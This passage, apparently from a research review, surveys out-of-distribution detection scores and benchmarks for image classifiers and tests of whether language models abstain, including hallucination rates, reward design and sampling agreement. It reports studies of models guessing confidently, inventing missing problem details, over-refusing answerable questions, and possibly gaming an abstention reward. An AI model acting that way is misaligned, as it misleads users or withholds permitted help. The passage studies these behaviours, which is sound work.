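If two networks both give cat and dog 50% each, the disagreement is 0 because their predictions are identical. If one is certain of cat and the other of dog, the average is again 50% each, but the disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. High disagreement means the training data did not determine which known label fits.

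Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, report AUROCs for the first three scores on two standard ImageNet networks:

| | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The Mahalanobis distance is the worst of the three scores on ResNet-50 and the best on the other network. A variant that normalises the features first recovers much of the shortfall on ResNet-50, reaching 0.75 and 0.95. Every score does worse on near inputs because, as Shin and Kim explain, near inputs activate the features typical of their predicted class much as ordinary images do, while far inputs mostly fail to activate them. Their own method measures deviations along the 16 feature directions most active for the predicted class and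 adds the result to an existing score. It raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of score and network tested, though often only slightly. For the Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.81, and 64% of near inputs still passed at the 95% threshold.

### Features learned for a different task

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve this, because the network learned its features to tell the known classes apart, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their network for airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of its test images correctly, but its distance score barely separated dogs from the known classes. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.

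Li and colleagues then looked for the same problem in four networks trained on ImageNet: two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). For each network and each collection of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images of both kinds. They call this classifier an oracle because real flags are built without access to the unfamiliar images. On the harder collections, even the oracle misclassified some images. They call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is somewhat too strong, because a classifier with curved boundaries might separate images that a linear one cannot.

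A second loss comes from features that don't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images but still add to the distance. The researchers found the main directions in which the features varied across both kinds of image, kept the best-performing number of them (between 32 and 256), and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

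A developer could not have made that selection without the unfamiliar images, and it did not transfer to other image collections. In ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD collection, improved detection on that collection but made detection significantly worse on textures and on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs.

Scores based on the network's uncertainty can flag familiar images and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is rightly uncertain which label to give, even though the photographs are familiar. The scores separated these images poorly from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Networks were also confident about many pictures of stripes, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and the scores detected these pictures at close to chance. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, the softmax flag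 missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold.

### Attempted repairs

*Outlier exposure* adds a collection of unfamiliar images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images. Li and colleagues tested this on a network trained to classify the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Detection improved for most collections of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers used in training. Accuracy also fell by over 10% on corrupted or differently sourced pictures of the ten known classes, which the network should still handle.

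Adding an explicit "none of these" class also depends on the examples used. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Ensembles have a different problem. Their members' disagreement reflects how far the training data leave the label open, so it should shrink as the data grow, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist. Li and colleagues showed this using a statistical approximation of many possible final layers, all classifying airplanes, dogs and trucks from the same features. More training data made the layers agree more and made detection worse. Whole networks trained from different starting points probably keep disagreeing for longer as data are added than single layers do, so the size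 of the effect in a real ensemble is uncertain.

Scale helps, but even in the largest model tested, a DINOv2 vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best ordinary score was well short of the oracle. Part of the apparent gain from more data may be an artefact. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for models whose earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from that larger collection, so they were no longer unfamiliar to these models.

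An input's probability under the training distribution does not determine whether another source is more likely to have produced it. This limits generative models, which seem better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs because they estimate that probability. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values assigns −2 and 2 the same probability, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns lower probabilities to larger values and reaches 0.92. The researchers found the same conflict in ResNet-50's features, where detection steadily improved as they made the model of familiar images worse. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures, many of which it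 could reconstruct accurately although it had never trained on them.

### New inputs and wrong outputs

An unfamiliar input need not lead to a wrong output, as Guérin and colleagues found with brightened photographs. One of Li and colleagues' tests illustrates this with text. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on photo captions. About 95% of the pairs went unflagged, which counts as a failure to detect unfamiliar inputs. But SNLI sets the same task with the same three answers, and the user needs no warning when the model answers correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may prefer a model that copes with scans from a new hospital to one that merely flags them.

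Jaeger and colleagues had criticized the whole field of OOD detection for this. Papers commonly cite silent classifier failures as their motive, but then score flags on whether they mark unfamiliar inputs. This scoring penalizes a flag for marking a familiar image that the classifier got wrong. The tests also consist almost entirely of new classes and leave out other changes that can cause errors, such as blur, noise or unseen varieties of a known class.

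To compare flags by the errors they catch, the researchers ran methods from four separate research fields on six datasets. They measured the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all thresholds. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the results were:

| Test images | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 1.4% | 2.1% |
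| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

In the last three rows, every accepted unfamiliar image counts as an error. The Mahalanobis distance does better only on some new classes, and it more than doubles the error rate on unseen varieties of known classes. In the full study, no published alternative beat the softmax baselines across the range of changes.

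Earlier comparisons may have understated how well the softmax score works because of rounding. When a network is very confident, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the vision transformer's AUROC for detecting its own errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

A system can use two flags, one for novelty and one for likely error, and accept an output only if it passes both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairs on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and unfamiliar images far from the training data, adding the best novelty score to softmax cut the average error rate among accepted outputs from 36.8% to 31.3%. With unfamiliar images closer to the training data, the best novelty score cut it only from 20.2% to 19.6%.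 These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test images to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so adding a second score could never appear to raise the error rate.

### Whether rankings carry over

A hospital that chooses a flag by its results on ImageNet may get one that works poorly on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on 14 medical datasets, built around three tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Scores based on logits or probabilities tend to do better than those based on features on natural images, but they did worse on these medical images. For near inputs, the average AUROC was 0.53 for the softmax probability, 0.49 for energy and 0.79 for the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC for the Mahalanobis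 distance varied widely by task, from 0.96 on brain scans to 0.63 on tissue slides.

The surgical videos show how a confidence score can do worse than chance. When the network labelled an instrument in a familiar video as a grasper, its mean confidence was 79%. Its mean confidence in the same label was 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery in pigs, where the instruments were new to it. The new instruments' features were close to those of graspers, and the network seems to have used that label for instruments that fitted no other class.

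One method reached an average of 0.96, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. The method combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer, including early layers that respond to colours and edges. It separated familiar from unfamiliar tissue almost perfectly when the scanner, institution and species had all changed, but did much worse when the cancer type changed and the scanner and institution stayed the same. It appears to detect changes in equipment or staining more than changes in disease. Its developers also need unfamiliar examples to set the weight of each layer.

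*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on four sets of natural images to look for a pattern behind such reversals. It grouped the unfamiliar collections into near, middle and far by measured distance. Scores based on probabilities were best at catching errors on familiar images, in agreement with Jaeger and colleagues. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the network. In a convolutional network, energy and the largest logit worked best on near inputs, and scores based on the geometry of the features did comparatively better on more distant ones. In a fine-tuned vision transformer, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a simplified model of the training features reconstructs a new image's features.

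Eight measurements of how tightly a network's features cluster by class partly predicted which scores would suit it. When a predictor fitted on one convolutional design was applied to another, the best score on its shortlists came closer to the ideal choice than any single fixed score did, reducing the shortfall by 55% to 80%. On 47 ImageNet models, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. The method is useful between closely related networks, but a developer with a different kind of network still has to test the scores.

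The same instability appears in vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, so a user can change the classes without retraining. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven flags, using each of 17 datasets in turn as the familiar data. Every flag let through more than 80% of unfamiliar images on at least one dataset. Some flags measure how strongly the image matches its best class, and others measure how far that class stands out from the rest. On photographs of bird species, a flag of the first type let through 2% of unfamiliar images and one of the second type let through 23%, but on ImageNet the second flag let through fewer. A flag that also compares the image with words for things outside the class list reduced the share of unfamiliar images let through by 13 percentage points on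 ImageNet but raised it by 38 points on handwritten digits.

### The case for a cheap filter

Despite these weaknesses, there is still a case for using the flags. A softmax or energy flag needs no retraining and almost no extra computation, and some of the inputs it has to catch are obvious mistakes, such as a scan of the wrong organ. In Gutbrod and colleagues' brain-scan benchmark, five of the 24 methods perfectly separated heart and abdominal scans from brain scans. Models can also make more errors on unfamiliar inputs. In the thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) found that models for intensive care and for predicting falls performed worse on out-of-distribution patients. Existing flags caught the obvious cases in medical records but were poor at detecting subtler ones.

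*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes a filter for gross mistakes, which checks only whether an input belongs to the same general domain as the training data, such as X-rays. For an X-ray model, the usual near and far test collections all lie outside that domain, so the filter detects them well. It performs poorly on new classes within the domain, such as forests and rivers shown to a satellite-image model trained on residential and industrial areas, so a second detector handles those.

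This argument is sound as long as someone checks that the filter works on the system in question. Experimenters decide which inputs count as "far", and the network's features may not reflect that judgment. In the surgical benchmark, the far inputs were images of bowel polyps and videos of eye surgery, which no surgeon would confuse with a gallbladder operation. The softmax flag scored 0.33 on them, the energy flag 0.34 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.51.

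### Inputs that the experimenter chose

A benchmark result depends on the pair of collections the experimenter chose, and sometimes that choice is mistaken. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of documents to a class that the experimenters had labelled unfamiliar although the model had trained on it. The detector correctly treated these documents as familiar, which lowered its score. This mistake is probably uncommon, since a check of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no other case. Overlap in content is harder to exclude. De la Jara and colleagues found an image that appears both in ImageNet and in Places, a collection that older benchmarks treat as far-OOD. They also found that between 94% and 99% of images in the traditional unfamiliar collections passed a threshold for overall similarity that 95% of ImageNet images pass.

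A flag's thresholds also depend on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues set the two thresholds of a paired flag using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar source, then tested the flag on handwritten digits. The F1 score, which here combines the precision and coverage of correct accepted answers, was 26.0 out of 100, compared with 31.9 when the thresholds were chosen on the digits themselves. In real use, developers can't choose thresholds on future inputs because they don't have them yet. The flag's precision also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive, and a benchmark doesn't provide that rate.

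Adding more test collections narrows the uncertainty but cannot remove it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier proof about flags that reduce an input to a single number, or score. If many different images share the same score, one can make some of them more common and others rarer without changing how often each score occurs. The flag then goes off exactly as often on this new source of images as on the familiar one. Such sources exist for practically any scoring method, however many test collections it has passed, but the proof does not show whether a deployed system would ever encounter one.

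The same reduction to one number limits what a person can do with a correct flag. Jaziri and colleagues found that several flags separated CIFAR-10 from altered and unrelated images with high AUROC, but gave heavily overlapping scores to the different kinds of unfamiliar image. An operator might clean up a noisy picture, discard an irrelevant one and collect training data for a new class, but often can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

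## Tests of whether language models abstain when they should

A language model can answer "I don't know" or point out what information a question is missing, which is a plainer signal than an unfamiliarity score. This signal is useful only if the model abstains on the questions it would get wrong and answers most of the others.

### When an answer is worth the risk

In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. The program should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad errors and refusals are.

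Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − c × (1 − p)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its probability of being right, p, is greater than c / (1 + c). To encourage answers only above a threshold t, a tester can set c = t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose this formula for testing language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but they give the penalty at 75% as 2, which doesn't match it.

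Abstaining can have a downside too. If each refusal loses 1 point because it takes up a nurse's time, the threshold in the same example falls from 75% to 50%.

Chow's rule needs an estimate of p, which can come from a language model's word probabilities or from the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question. If the estimate is wrong, the decision may be wrong too. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, and only 60 are right. With a penalty of 3, the expected score at that confidence is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 points per answer, so the model answers every time. Its actual average is 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60. Raising the threshold to 90% would not prevent these errors, because the rule withholds only answers with confidence below the threshold.

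### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth uses a language model to grade whole responses, and its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a made-up fact.

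A model that guesses when unsure therefore scores higher on nearly all of these tests than one that has the same knowledge but abstains, and a developer who selects for high scores will prefer the model that guesses. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model trained only to imitate text will state falsehoods even if the text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, most of which training text rarely mentions, the model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can turn those errors into abstentions. The researchers therefore argue that hallucination is not inevitable, and note that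 a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

The proposed remedy is to change the main benchmarks rather than add special tests for hallucination. Each question would state the confidence threshold and the matching penalty. A tester could then vary the threshold and check whether the model's answers are right at least that often. The argument establishes what the tests reward, but not how much of current models' guessing is caused by the tests.

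### What a "hallucination rate" divides by what

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that does penalize wrong answers. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the model has to answer from memory. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

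100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so by Chow's rule the threshold is 50%. The firm also reports a hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly. On the current leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting answers 79% of questions correctly and has a main score of 67, which implies that out of every 100 questions it gets 12 wrong and answers 9 partially or not at all. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 / 21, or 57%, but only about 13% of its answers are wrong if partially correct ones are excluded. The 57% describes how the model behaves when it lacks the full answer. The 13% is close to selective risk, which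 matters more to someone reading an answer.

Figures for released models from fall 2026 vary widely:

| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | Current | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | Current | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Current | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | Current | about 57%, calculated from its other scores |

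A model can have a low rate with little knowledge. The very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0% and a main score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. The rate can also rise as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and leaves 20 unanswered, for a rate of 50% (20 of 40). If an improved version correctly answers 15 of the unanswered questions and still gets 20 wrong, its rate rises to 80% (20 of 25).

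The two numbers can therefore show different amounts of progress. In November 2025 the best model in the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an accuracy of 36% and a main score of 4.8, which implies about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 49%. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 gave only 12 wrong answers per 100, on a version of the test from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. It made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, and its hallucination rate was no lower. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, but only modestly higher accuracy.

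Published rates with the same name may not be comparable. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later. Both figures are far below 51%, presumably because they are based on different questions or a different denominator.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested what models do with questions that have no definite answer, or none that the model could give from the information it has. They combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 such questions, along with answerable ones, and sorted them into six kinds:

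| Kind | Obstacle | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Nobody has established it | How many languages will people speak in 2200? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Einstein refuse his Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person's view | Is opera better than ballet? |
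| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail | A dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should it get? |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several readings | Who is the prime minister? |

To make more questions of the fifth kind, the researchers deleted the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, counting requests for clarification and caveats as abstentions. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

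The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers and almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made little difference, as versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average abstention rate.

Reasoning training made abstention worse. The researchers found that two models trained to write out long chains of reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics, where such training helps most. In one example, a model invented background that the problem had left out, then solved the completed problem. Letting a model reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or lowered it.

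Comparing saved versions of one model, Tülu 3, helped locate the cause. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example responses and human preferences, but it fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, since the model earns no such reward for admitting that a problem has no solution.

Some of the doubt appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer, so a user who reads the reasoning could get a warning that the answer omits. The reasoning can also give false warnings. When the judge also read the reasoning, it counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, particularly for a model trained to interrupt itself with "Wait". Instructions describing when to abstain raised abstention without significantly increasing such mistakes.

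We can infer little about confident errors from these results. When a problem is missing a number, the problem's text gives the model evidence of the gap, but the model has no such evidence when it recalls a wrong fact as if it were true.

### Rewarding the model for stopping

If the reward causes the loss of abstention, a different reward should restore it. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested this on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They first found that reasoning models usually mention missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning on unanswerable questions, then continue anyway. Their reward penalizes the continuation:

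reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions the gap. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 and eventually abstains, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops at sentence 5, its reward is 1. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found that the first mention stayed at about the same point or moved earlier.

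Training raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained by an average of 15 to 18 percentage points (the paper gives two figures). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward that counted only correctness, including correct abstentions, also increased abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Rewarding correct abstentions therefore seems to matter most, while the efficiency term mainly saves computation. The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, so the gain may be smaller on questions from other sources.

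### Facts that appeared after training

It is hard to verify that a model doesn't know a fact, because it may have learned that fact from anywhere in its training text. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, used dates to solve this problem. They collected the March 31, 2025 versions of pages from a wiki about the video game Minecraft and wrote 700 questions that those pages answer. They wrote another 300 questions about features documented only on later pages. They also checked whether models could answer these 300 questions without help, which would suggest that the models had already seen the later pages.

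One question is how much protection copper horse armor provides. The old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions, so a model should say that the information is missing. Qwen3 32B instead said that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and so provided no protection. The researchers call this a *premise denial* and do not count it as an abstention, because a missing page doesn't prove that the item does not exist.

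The test covered 27 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 40 settings. Without documents, the models correctly abstained on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. This rose to 56.4% when a search program supplied five passages from the old pages. Allowing the models to request further searches lowered the abstention rate to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions, which went from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model correctly abstained on a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a passage on Magma Cubes and used that to answer.

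Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. Without documents, turning reasoning on significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models that allow the choice and significantly increased it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became premise denials, so this result changes if a premise denial counts as an abstention.

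### Better self-knowledge or a higher threshold

A model can abstain more often on unanswerable questions by abstaining more often on everything. The Minecraft test included three models trained specifically to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Given the benchmark's mix of questions, it refused about 268 unanswerable questions and about 395 answerable ones, so roughly 60% of its refusals were of answerable questions. Some of those refusals were reasonable, since the search program failed to find the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions.

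Thakur and colleagues compared this result with the best trade-offs reached by the other models, a line showing the highest rate of correct abstention for each share of answerable questions attempted. The three trained models landed on or near that line, and the researchers conclude that training moved them along it rather than beyond it. This is good evidence that training mostly raised the threshold for answering, but it is not conclusive, because the line comes from other and often larger models. A model with 3 billion parameters might not have been able to reach it just by refusing more often, in which case training also taught it something about its own limits.

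Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of added self-knowledge in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. To label each training question, they had the original model attempt it five times and used a program to check each attempt against the known answer. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. Reinforcement learning then gave the model +1 for a decision that matched the label and −1 otherwise.

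On mathematics, the average of Qwen3-4B's F1 scores for its decisions to solve or delegate rose from 0.51 to 0.80, and its problem-solving ability did not decline. But training the same model to copy the labels directly left it with only 13% of its mathematical performance.

Some of that improvement is a matter of threshold, because the untrained models attempted almost everything. To find out whether the models had learned more, the researchers ran several checks:

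- One supervised version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the questions and could actually solve 81.8%, so its threshold was almost exactly right. Yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted everything. The version trained by reinforcement learning made 87.8% of its decisions correctly.
- The researchers shuffled each model's decisions among questions from the same source, such as school problems or competition problems. The real decisions scored 3.4 to 9.6 percentage points higher than the shuffled ones. The models had therefore learned more than that competition problems are hard, though the difference was modest.
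- On programming problems, decisions followed the model's own success rate much more closely than that of an unrelated model. The partial correlations were 0.22 to 0.32 with the former and 0.04 to 0.09 with the latter.

Threshold changes alone cannot explain these results, so the training did let the model use some knowledge of its own ability when deciding whether to answer. Using that knowledge also improved accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered 69% of the mathematics questions correctly on its own. With a much larger model available, accuracy rose to 80% when Qwen3-4B chose which questions to delegate, compared with 72% when it delegated the same number at random.

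Training may not have given the model new information, however. Agreement among five answers from the untrained model predicted its ability on mathematics almost as well, with a score of 0.78. The trained model's main advantage is that it decides before using computation on full answers.

### Errors the model does not know about

The labels in this training cover some errors that the model cannot detect. If the model gives the same wrong answer five times, its consistency suggests that the answer is right, but the question is labelled as one to delegate because the answer doesn't match the answer key. In use, the model has no key, so it must recognise when a new question resembles those it used to get wrong. The overall scores do not show how often this works for confident errors, because they combine those errors with ones the model was already uncertain about. The model may also decide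 to solve a mathematics question that it usually gets wrong, since one success in five attempts was enough to label such a question solvable.

Another approach, used in OpenAI's December 2025 work on confessions, has a model answer first and then report its own errors. In principle, the report can reveal what the answer left out, such as the doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues found in written reasoning, or an instruction that the model deliberately ignored. It is less useful when the model recalls a false link as a fact, a problem that also limited Cheang and colleagues' refusal training. For example, a model that wrongly names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace could truthfully report that it detected no mistake.

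## Tests of agreement between samples and between models

A model that finds no mistake in its answer may still give a different one when someone repeats the question. Language models usually pick each word at random, favoring likelier words, so a program can ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. If the question has one right answer and the model gives three different ones, a person can tell that at least two are wrong without knowing which answer is right.

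### Measuring the spread of answers

*Self-consistency* is the share of a model's answers to a repeated question that agree with the most common one. A model that names Lyon as someone's birthplace in six answers out of ten has a self-consistency of 60%. Counting is easy when the answer is a letter or a number, but free-text answers such as "Lyon" and "He was born in Lyon" must first be recognized as the same.

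*Semantic entropy* deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it as a detector of made-up answers in the journal *Nature* in 2024, building on a paper from the year before. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. A program samples several answers, and a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares them, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

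H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

If six of ten answers mean Lyon, three mean Paris and one means Marseille, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean Lyon, it is 0. If the answers were not grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of "Lyon" would score 2.30, the same as ten different cities.

Yang and colleagues note that Farquhar's method detects only a subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes as arbitrary and incorrect. The method misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently. If the person was born in Lille and the model answers "Lyon" all ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for a correct answer. Semantic entropy depends only on the model's own output distribution, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, so extra samples measure that distribution more exactly but cannot show that its most likely answer is wrong.

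### Certain and wrong about a known fact

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model repeats a wrong answer despite having learned the right one. They kept only trivia and search questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked these questions again after a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. Finally, they checked whether the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

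Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold, and confident wrong answers appeared with both measures of certainty, word probabilities and semantic entropy. Training a model to follow instructions made its certainty less informative. In the base version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

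One of the preambles practically encouraged mistakes by describing a student named Bob who only needed to pass a test and was better off guessing than leaving a blank. The follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), therefore added neutral prompts and prompts that demanded accuracy. Models still got 3% to 14% of the questions they had earlier answered correctly wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it named the Arctic fox. With the neutral prompts, models gave 9% to 43% of their wrong answers with high certainty. The format may have caused some of these errors, because the prompts included three worked examples in the knowledge test and only one afterwards.

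To check that the models encoded the right answers, the researchers shifted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

Methods that withhold uncertain answers missed many of these errors. In the first study, methods that measured the diversity of sampled answers missed more than those that used probabilities. In *HACK*, prompts meant to make the model more careful caught the smallest share of the errors it made with certainty, and certainty measures did somewhat better. Probes of the model's activations caught the most, especially when trained on extra examples of such errors.

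Rewording the question may be a simpler remedy. The errors made with certainty under two neutral prompts overlapped by 13% to 41% on average, compared with 4% to 14% for random selections of errors. This is more than chance would explain, but a second wording would still often have changed the answer or made the model less certain of it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that a rephrased question corrects from errors that recur under every phrasing. Rewording can help only with the first kind. The paper calls the recurring kind "confabulations", nearly the opposite of Farquhar's usage, so a claim to detect confabulations can mean two very different things.

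### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how far one can trust a model that keeps giving the same answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 answers in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each entry in the results is one participant's 50 answers to one question, and it counts as wrong if the most common answer is wrong. On GPQA:

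| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, same questions | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |

A system that accepted GPT-4.1's answers only at 80% agreement or higher would discard almost a quarter of them but reduce its error rate by only four percentage points. The same rule works better for the smaller model, which agrees with itself less often. Across all models and both tests, agreement and correctness had a positive but weak rank correlation, between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement can still save computation. A program that stopped sampling once the answers converged needed 60% fewer samples for the same accuracy.

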